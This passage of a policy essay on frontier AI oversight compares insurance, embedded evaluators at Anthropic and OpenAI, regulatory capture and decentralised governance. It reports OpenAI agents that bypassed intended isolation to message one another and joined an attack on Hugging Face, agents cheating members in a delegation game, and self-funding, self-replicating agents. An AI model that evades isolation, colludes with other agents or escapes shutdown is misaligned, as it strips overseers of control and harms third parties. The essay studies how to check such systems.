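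Weil concedes that this stops working for the largest catastrophes. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than private insurers could pay. If leniency raises the chance of a disaster of that size by one in 10,000, the expected cost to society rises by $1.6 billion. An insurer with $10 billion can lose no more than its capital, so its expected loss rises by only $1 million. Weil writes that insurers have no more at stake in these risks than a paid auditor.

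Weil therefore adds other measures for catastrophes. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and could be sued for false ones, and the government would keep direct oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. All frontier developers might share the cost of a disaster that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss. He expects ordinary insurance to provide some protection too, because better containment and security against theft reduce both small and large harms.

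Having money at risk does not guarantee good judgement either. Before 2008 a subsidiary of the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, and it misjudged those losses so badly that the Federal Reserve had to lend AIG $85 billion. Competing insurers can also charge too little for years before a large claim arrives. Weil accepts that insurance needs careful design so that, for example, insurers hold enough capital to cover losses and developers bear part of each loss.

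### How supporters of IVOs reply

Supporters mainly rely on licensing to address the conflict of interest. A government can revoke the licence of an IVO that grades too easily, which would end its business. In the illustration above, a verifier with a licence worth $200 million would be better off reporting honestly even though the developer picks it, because a 5% chance of losing the licence is an expected loss of $10 million, while a strict report costs only $4 million. Under Ball's scheme, revocation would also remove legal protection from every developer the body had certified.

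Weil objects that the government would need the expertise to second-guess technical judgements, and its lack of that expertise was the reason for using IVOs. The objection is strong if a regulator has to review every report in depth. It is weaker if the regulator rechecks only a sample, because a small expert team can do that and the verifiers won't know in advance which reports it will choose.

IVO supporters can also say that the two proposals depend on each other. An insurer needs a source of information about a model's dangers, and a licensed verifier is an obvious choice. An IVO can also examine catastrophic risks that barely affect insurance premiums.

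It is probably best to let insurers hire the verifiers for ordinary harms, such as fraud and data theft, where claims are frequent enough to make bad judgement expensive. For catastrophic risks, a public body should assign the verifier, because neither fees nor claims give anyone enough reason to be strict. Weil wrote in July that SB 813, California's IVO bill, had failed, but the legislature passed it in August, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

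### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors governments place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access the same month. A White House accord with AI companies, released on 29 September, also calls for outside assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The omission matters even though her firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules.

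Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Earlier terms were much weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, although it redacted nothing.

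The new access soon produced a public disagreement. In August, Anthropic had published a report which estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it also thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had good reason to leave out.

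Readers could not check most of the evidence, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of what the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is reasonable, because publishing a developer's best training methods could make AI development faster and more dangerous. But a regulator with a duty of secrecy could read the full version without helping Anthropic's competitors.

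Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees. He thinks these ties would disqualify many of METR's staff under the rules for financial auditors. Lilian Edwards, a retired law professor, called embedding auditors in companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. But he also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents.

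Gyges's more serious point is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The disagreement in November shows that METR is willing to criticise the company, but nobody knows what would happen if METR recommended stopping a profitable release. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it did not intend to claim that it had audited a company or provided meaningful oversight.

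Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If a tenth of Anthropic's share went to Accenture as fees, that would be $20 million a year, and the earlier illustration would require Accenture to have more than $160 million at stake, which a firm of its size easily has. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so an alarming report could hurt its other work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

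### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ:

| Assessor | Main task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
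| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and each request for more access |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, but such an offer would test any assessor's independence.

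The terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which could discourage the people with the most worrying things to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

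The publication rules offer real protection but leave large gaps. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

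Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include OpenAI's most capable ones. But Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there. OpenAI may also ask assessors to delay publication. A few weeks' delay gives a company time to fix a security hole, but a delay that lasts until after a model's release makes the report much less useful to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

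### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The METR inquiry of August 2026 shows how an evaluator can depend on a company without taking a fee. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Stan adds that METR used a model from the same family as one of the attackers.

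The credits are a smaller problem than they seem, because the investigators needed them to read more than a thousand very long transcripts and nobody could spend them on salaries. A common fund should still pay for such work, because a company that supplies the computing can also limit it.

OpenAI's control over the scope of the inquiry mattered more. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement left out: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI had the most to lose on these subjects. The scope also excluded similar agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May.

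A narrow scope can make an accurate audit almost useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools but seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers had a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applied to their tools, so a missing audit did not prove a violation.

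Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this concern affected some decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. In the incentive condition, F would here be the value of being invited back, which for a non-profit evaluator may be greater than any fee.

The inquiry improved because the investigators complained. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they noted gaps in the evidence, the company invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. If they had had a right to demand those records, the result would have depended less on OpenAI's goodwill.

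### Capture of public regulators

A government could employ the checkers itself. The companies they check would then no longer pay them, but could still influence them in other ways. The bank supervisors whom Amodei took as a model have had this problem. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had been too deferential, and one person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

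Staff moves can also weaken independence, since an official who hopes to work for a company may avoid offending it. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that government lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had generally been tougher, perhaps to show off their skill. AI companies pay far more than governments, and few people have the right expertise, so a waiting period before officials can join a company they examined is worth having, though a very long one would make recruitment harder.

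Regulators also depend on companies for information. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency about the flight-control software involved. An AI regulator that sees only the tests a developer chooses to submit would depend on the developer in the same way.

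Political pressure can come from the company or from the government. In 2006 the regulator of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, reported that during an investigation the company's lobbyists had tried to use Congress's control over the regulator's budget against it. AI companies could do the same. Governments also buy frontier models and want their own country's developers to stay ahead, so ministers may not want to hear that a leading product is unsafe.

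Public agencies have some defences that private verifiers lack. A law can give them the power to demand documents, fund them through a levy that doesn't need a yearly vote, and let courts review their decisions. These defences don't guarantee independence, so a public regulator's assessments need outside scrutiny as much as a private verifier's do.

### A checklist for any checking arrangement

Five questions cover most of the ways a developer or government could influence a checker. The table applies them to two current arrangements.

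| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff | A public body assigns and rotates qualified checkers |
| Who pays? | METR's policy is to take no payment from developers | No fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing | All developers pay a levy into a common fund |
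| Who sees what? | METR has access like an employee's | Transluce sees what OpenAI approves | The checker can demand records and interview staff in private |
| Who may publish? | METR, after redactions that Anthropic can require | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models | The checker publishes, an outside body settles disputes over redactions, and the regulator gets the full text |
| Who can revoke the role? | Anthropic | OpenAI | A public body, for stated reasons and subject to appeal |

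Changing who pays the checker does little for its independence if the developer can still dismiss it or refuse it access. A voluntary scheme with no public body behind it could usefully start with a multi-year contract that the developer cannot cancel after a critical report.

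## Deciding which powers to disperse

A public body that assigned verifiers would stop developers from choosing their own, but it would also become the office that developers and governments most wanted to control. Decentralised governance tries to avoid such an office. If one agency overlooks a danger, another with an overlapping remit can still act, because it does not take orders from the first.

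The theory behind this is polycentric governance, the Ostroms' idea of many independent decision centres under common rules. In Vincent Ostrom's 1972 account, nobody has a final monopoly on the legitimate use of force, so the law can bind the rulers too. The centres coordinate by mutual adjustment, each changing its own policy in response to what the others do.

In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Elinor Ostrom (2010) recalls early studies of American cities that compared police departments serving similar neighbourhoods. Her team never found a large department that gave citizens better direct service than smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. Across 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. But crime laboratories and radio networks worked better when only a few organisations ran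 them, so the right degree of dispersal depended on the service.

### Eight conditions for sharing a resource

Elinor Ostrom became better known for studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems run by their users. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* gives the example of eastern Spain, where farmers have shared water for nearly a thousand years. Local associations ration the water in each canal, and a court in Valencia has met every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between communities.

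Long-lasting systems for managing shared resources tended to meet eight conditions. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies of shared resources, and about two-thirds supported the conditions. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies these conditions to data, chips and models, but frontier AI meets few of them.

| Condition | In a lasting irrigation system | In frontier AI |
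|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which farms may take water | Few companies train frontier models, but anyone can use a published one |
| Rules that fit local conditions and share costs fairly | Farmers who get more water do more maintenance | Developers earn the profits, while strangers bear much of the risk |
| A say for the people affected | Farmers can change the rules | Most people a model could harm have no vote where its developer is based |
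| Monitors who answer to the users | Neighbours see who takes too much | Outsiders see little of what happens inside a company |
| Penalties that start small | A first offence costs little | Suitable for a late report, useless after an irreversible release |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A local water court | Lawsuits that can take years |
| Official respect for self-government | The state lets farmers make their own rules | Mostly met, since the law recognises cooperatives, foundations and open licences |
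| Several layers of organisation | Canal associations below a regional court | State and national laws, but no global body to settle conflicts |

The conditions fit the use of AI better than its development. Cosmos Institute points out that oncologists learn how AI performs in cancer care by working with it, so a central regulator cannot know this in advance. The institute wants professional bodies to govern such uses, while states handle the security of frontier model weights and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. This division is sensible, although a profession may call a tool unsafe because the tool threatens its members' jobs.

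Frontier AI development is poorly suited to dispersed control because much of the harm falls on outsiders. A farmer who votes for a lax water rule may lose water too, but a state that lets a developer take risks gains jobs and taxes while most of the possible victims live elsewhere.

Elinor Ostrom thought that polycentric governance could help with global problems such as climate change. A city that cuts its emissions often gets cleaner air and lower energy bills, and its cuts add to everyone else's. If countries responsible for 90% of emissions halved them, global emissions would fall by 45% even if the others did nothing.

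Restraint in AI does not add up in this way. If nine developers guard a model that can design a pathogen and a tenth publishes one just as capable, the nine have achieved very little. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful party. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of making such a mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

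1 − (1 − p)^n

Spreading the power to cause an irreversible problem makes people less safe. If each developer has a 2% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one of them does is 18% with ten developers and 64% with fifty. But people are safer when more checkers can look for problems. By the same formula, five checkers who each have a 40% chance of noticing a danger will together catch it 92% of the time, as long as they do not all rely on the same test.

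### What each body can detect and compel

| Body | What it can detect | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| States and countries | Whatever their laws make companies report | Fines, corrections or exclusion from their market |
| Courts | Evidence in documents that a judge orders a company to produce | Compensation, or an order to stop |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden test results and broken promises | Nothing directly |
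| Outside researchers | Flaws in models they can use or download | Nothing directly |
| Open-source communities | Flaws in published code, data and weights | Removal from their own project or website |
| Token-voting networks | Whatever their software records | Loss of payments or deposits inside the network |

Aviation shows why it helps to have several governments with the power to act. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did, although the FAA knew the aircraft best. Similarly, California's attorney general did not have to wait for a federal regulator before suing OpenAI in November 2026.

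However, a government's reach ends at its border. Elinor Ostrom acknowledged the problem of leakage, in which an activity moves to a place with weaker rules. European limits on emissions may have pushed some factories abroad, and a strict AI law could push training runs abroad too. The strict country could still exert some influence over developers that charge for their models by controlling sales.

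Courts can force a company to hand over documents that no regulator has asked for, but they usually act after someone has been harmed. On 12 November 2026, non-profits including Public Citizen filed a suit in San Francisco asking a court to act earlier, by stopping OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

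Private plaintiffs under that law normally have to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear hasn't happened yet. If they won, one judge would have more immediate power over frontier AI than any American regulator, but would have little technical staff and no authority over developers in China. Even if the suit failed, it could be useful because it might make internal risk assessments public.

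Whistleblowers and researchers depend on others to act on what they find. Publicity is sometimes enough to make a company respond. In May 2024, after reports that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. A company under less public scrutiny might have ignored the complaint, so California's law now protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Outside researchers have less protection, and a developer can close the account of someone who tests its model in ways it objects to.

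### One national rule or many state rules

Companies would prefer to follow a single set of rules, and following several does cost them money. Elinor Ostrom accepted a version of this complaint, noting that inconsistent policies can make the market for a new technology too small to justify developing it.

Many differences between state laws are manageable. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. It has to file two reports, but a company spending billions on AI can handle the extra work. The laws would truly conflict if one state required developers to publish details of a security test and another forbade it. No company could obey both, so a federal authority would have to decide.

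Another argument for a national rule is democratic. Running two versions of a safety programme is expensive, so a developer will often apply the strictest large state's rule everywhere. Texans then live under rules made by California lawmakers they cannot vote for. National security is also a federal responsibility, and the federal government has classified information about foreign threats that states cannot access.

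Supporters of state laws reply that nobody yet knows which rules work. States can try different audits, reporting deadlines and penalties, then copy whatever succeeds. This argument is good for frequent events, such as incident reports, but weak for catastrophes, which are too rare for anyone to compare results across states. And if developers follow the strictest rule everywhere, the states are no longer testing different rules.

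A better reason to keep the states involved is that it makes regulation harder to capture. Mortgage lending before 2008 offers evidence of this. Several states had passed laws against predatory loans. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency funded by fees from the banks it supervises, ruled that most such laws did not apply to national banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later concluded that such federal overrides had left borrowers without adequate protection. A lobby can win over one agency more easily than fifty legislatures, although a small legislature with no technical staff may itself be easy to persuade.

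Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws without federal rules to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The FRONTIER Act has a clause on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

Car emissions rules offer a compromise. The Clean Air Act sets a national standard and lets California apply for permission to set a stricter one, which other states may copy, so manufacturers face two standards at most. For AI, a national minimum with one stricter alternative would avoid most of the cost and keep a second centre of authority. However, the stricter standard would depend on permission that can be withdrawn, and Congress voted in 2025 to cancel three of California's permissions.

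The same dispute exists between countries. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that consolidating international AI governance is premature because the technology is changing too quickly for one institution to keep up. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a federal system of checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems. This design assumes the institutions of a liberal democracy, so it offers little help with a developer in an authoritarian country.

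### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any regime, because publishing the weights gives everyone the power to run and change the model. They are also only months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a somewhat larger gap in October.

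The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is wider. Even so, if a regulator makes closed developers block a dangerous use, people may be able to get the same ability from an open-weight model within three to seven months, which limits what rules for closed models can achieve. An American ban on publishing weights would not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent removal requests, but each person who had downloaded the files could share them again. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) cites a review of 16 unsolved technical problems, which found that filters, usage policies and central monitoring cannot give reliable assurances for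 open-weight models. A government can still order popular websites to remove a model, which would put off casual users but not a determined attacker.

The most promising safeguards therefore come before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small language models. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with safeguards added after training could resist. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody put into its prompt or let it search for. The method suits knowledge that few legitimate users need. It is less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because a model that is good at fixing software will also be good at attacking it.

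Open weights have large benefits too. Researchers can look inside the model, repeat one another's experiments and publish without a company's permission. EleutherAI, a research group, released 16 models called Pythia with 154 snapshots of each taken during training, so that anyone could study how abilities develop. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to a supplier, and no supplier can withdraw the model or raise its price. A group of experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) agreed that open release was a positive and lasting part of AI despite its risks.

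Open weights disperse control over using a model more than control over developing one. Volunteers can adapt Kimi, but they depend on a company with a large budget to train its successor. Use is concentrated too. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The agency did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so its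 report cannot show how many would have happened without open-weight models.

### Spreading defences

The agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This supports a strategy associated with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that society should speed up the defensive ones. He called this d/acc, short for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration.

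Buterin's argument is partly about political freedom. He thinks frightened people accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them when attack is easy, while small communities can govern themselves in places that are easy to defend, such as the mountains of Switzerland. He therefore wanted more investment in secure software, air filters, early warning of epidemics and tools that help people judge information. These defences work whether an attacker uses an open model, a stolen one or no AI at all, and they do not require anyone to monitor every computer.

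Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some time. If defenders can use a closed model to find weaknesses six months before attackers have an equally good open one, they can fix many of those weaknesses first. But somebody has to install the fixes, and a small hospital may run old software for years. The attacks of autumn 2026 succeeded largely against weaknesses that people already knew how to fix.

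Free riding makes this worse. Filtering viruses from an office building's air also protects the workers' families, but the owner pays the whole bill and will probably buy less filtration than society needs. Public money or building rules can correct this, so decentralised defence still needs a government with the power to tax. Some dangers may also favour the attacker for a long time, since a new pathogen can spread before anyone has made a vaccine.

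In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht objects that current incentives push towards systems incompatible with decentralisation, and so work against approaches based on a plurality of AI systems. Buterin also came to think that defence might not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he favoured legal liability first and, if that failed, a way to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, so nobody could use them to switch off only a rival's chips. The scheme is a form of approval by several parties, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated as speculative.

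### How AI communities govern themselves

Some developers already work without a conventional regulator or a single owner. The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable* (2025), a research diary by Luis Lozano Paredes, compares three of them. Prime Intellect writes its rules into software, checks contributors' work automatically and lets token holders vote. EleutherAI had no constitution or formal membership and relied on doing its research in public, where anyone could spot a mistake. Hugging Face, a company, sets rules for its website but leaves much of the moderation and documentation to users.

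Lozano Paredes concludes that such arrangements can complement or even replace state regulation. The diary describes how the communities work but doesn't measure how well they work, for example by counting the dangerous models they found or removed. The communities have good tools for improving quality and settling disputes among people who want to cooperate, but almost none for dealing with a member who takes a model and leaves.

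Voluntary communities also attract free riders, a limit that *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* identifies. Anyone can download a model, profit from it and leave the safety testing to others. The projects are also less decentralised than they look, because so many of them rely on Hugging Face to store their work. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they hit a company that much of the open-source world depends on.

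### Votes that few people hold

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions by voting with digital tokens, and software on a blockchain carries out the result. Token voting should make power easier to measure. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) presents the hopeful case for using DAOs in AI, in which thousands of people could pool money and computing power, compete with the largest companies and have a say in how their models behave.

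In practice, a few people usually hold most of the votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) examined 52 organisations that let token owners lend their votes to delegates. The largest delegate controlled 45% of the lent votes on average, and in the median organisation two delegates together controlled more than half. An analysis of 342 DAOs, cited in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), found that voters with more than 5% of the vote on a proposal held 76.2% of the voting power.

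Some of the concentration comes from features meant to improve participation or security. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and Messias (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs and found that registering tokens, locking them up as a deposit and delegating votes all helped concentrate power. Busy people skip registering and locking up their tokens, or delegate their votes to somebody well known.

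The exact figures depend on what researchers count. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports Gini coefficients above 0.99 for token ownership in four large DAOs, on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one holder has everything. But *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) points out that the two largest addresses at Uniswap, one of the four, hold tokens that cannot be used to vote. Excluding such addresses, 52 addresses have enough tokens to open a proposal. One person can own several addresses, so fewer than 52 people may hold this power.

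Changing the voting formula does not easily fix this. Under quadratic voting, a person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes instead of 10,000. But someone who splits those tokens among 100 false identities gets 10 votes from each, or 1,000 in total, and with 10,000 identities gets all 10,000 votes back. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) takes its title from this return to one vote per token. Checking identities would prevent it, but whoever ran the checks would become a new central authority.

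AI networks have similar problems. Own Your Mind's *Who actually governs the platform layer* (2026) scored four decentralised AI platforms on who actually decides about upgrades, money and strategy, and gave them between 2 and 12 points out of 20. The newsletter covers decentralised AI sympathetically, so it had little reason to score them harshly. A regulator dealing with such a network should ask for the names of the largest voters before accepting that nobody is in charge.

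### When leaving does not discipline a leader

Supporters of dispersed authority often assume that competition keeps leaders honest, because unhappy members can go elsewhere. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, tested this idea with a game. Players can join a group and share a fixed cost κ, so each member of a group of m pays κ/m. The leader can also cheat members for private gain. If a cheated member leaves, the leader's share of the cost rises by:

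κ/(m − 1) − κ/m = κ/(m(m − 1))

With κ = 1, the leader of a group of three pays 0.17 more per round after losing a member, while the leader of a group of twenty pays only 0.003 more. Members of larger groups pay less, but their leaders have less reason to treat any one member well. With the experiment's settings, groups of three to seven were big enough to be worth joining and small enough for the threat of departure to deter cheating, so thirty players would need at least five leaders.

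The researchers then ran the game ten times with 30 AI agents, all using GPT-6 Luna. Two or more groups of the right size existed in 117 of the 200 periods, so several centres of power did emerge. Leaders still captured 92% of the gains from cooperation when the agents started out independent. When all the agents started in one group, leaders captured 104%, so the members as a whole did worse than they would have alone.

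Members who were cheated always left at the next opportunity, but leaders could often replace them. GPT-6 Sol, a larger model that faced the same decisions, started new cheating in 42% of cases, compared with 32% for Luna, and its explanations mentioned replacements more often. AI agents in a simplified game are weak evidence about human institutions, and the ten runs used only five random seeds. But the mechanism is plausible elsewhere. For example, a platform with millions of users loses little when a few leave in protest, even if it has several competitors.

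### Systems that nobody can stop

Hu and Rong divide the dangers of decentralised AI into an accountability gap, where regulators cannot find anyone responsible for a system, and an incapacitation gap, where they can find someone responsible but that person cannot change or stop the system. Hu and Rong illustrate the incapacitation gap with Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the software kept running on the Ethereum blockchain.

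AI systems could end up in the same position. Volunteers have trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the public internet. Hu and Rong use the term "No-Off Problem" to mean that no single party can halt a model trained collectively. They also describe Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents when their tokens become valuable enough. Agents that fund themselves this way would not stop if a sponsor withdrew its money.

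They propose building limits into the technical systems that agents need, such as networks and payment software, because rules addressed to a person no longer work. They add that people must be able to see, challenge and democratically authorise those limits, or the engineers who write them would hold unaccountable power. This could work for a widely used payment network with few substitutes, but it is less convincing for open-source software, because anyone can copy the code and remove the limits.

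Before a system is launched, a regime should therefore decide who can stop it. A law could require every large training project to name a person or group with the technical means to halt it, and forbid companies from selling computing power to projects that have not named one. This would not work against a network of anonymous volunteers, but it would cover the startups that organise most decentralised training, because they are identifiable companies with investors and offices.

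### Many inspectors, fewer people who can release

The powers to test models, publish findings, report misconduct and sue are good candidates for wide dispersal. A poor inspector does limited damage if others can inspect the same model. But having many inspectors does not ensure that they are competent. In Elinor Ostrom's climate example, a study of 93 carbon-saving projects found that most of the consultants hired to approve them lacked the necessary knowledge, and that they spent only a few hours on each case. Inspectors of AI models should have to meet a common standard of competence, even if they answer to different governments.

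Several bodies should also be able to order a developer to pause, but this makes it more likely that a harmless model will be stopped. If each of five bodies independently has a 5% chance of stopping a harmless model, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them will. Short pauses that expire unless a court or a national regulator extends them would keep most of the protection and delay harmless models less.

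Fewer bodies should be able to permit publication of the most capable models' weights, because one careless approval is enough to release them and nobody can reverse it. A national regulator could make the decision after hearing from independent testers, with more than one official required to approve. This concentrates power over a valuable technology, so developers need a right of appeal and the regulator should have to publish its reasons. The regulator's decisions would also not cover foreign releases, so a country has to rely on its defences and on whatever other governments agree to do about those.

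## Comparing the three models on the same four cases

A governance model can work well on the problem it was designed for and badly on another. A fair comparison therefore tests each model on the same problems, as if the other two did not exist.

It makes sense to assume an ambitious version of compute governance, such as the one Belfield (2024) describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under this version, developers notify the government before a frontier training run and may eventually need its approval. Data centres report how customers use their chips, regulators halt undeclared runs, and a company that refuses oversight cannot build up a large stock of advanced chips. Under private governance alone, developers hire outside verifiers who can publish findings and withdraw a certificate. Under decentralised governance alone, states, courts, whistleblowers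 and researchers each act separately.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

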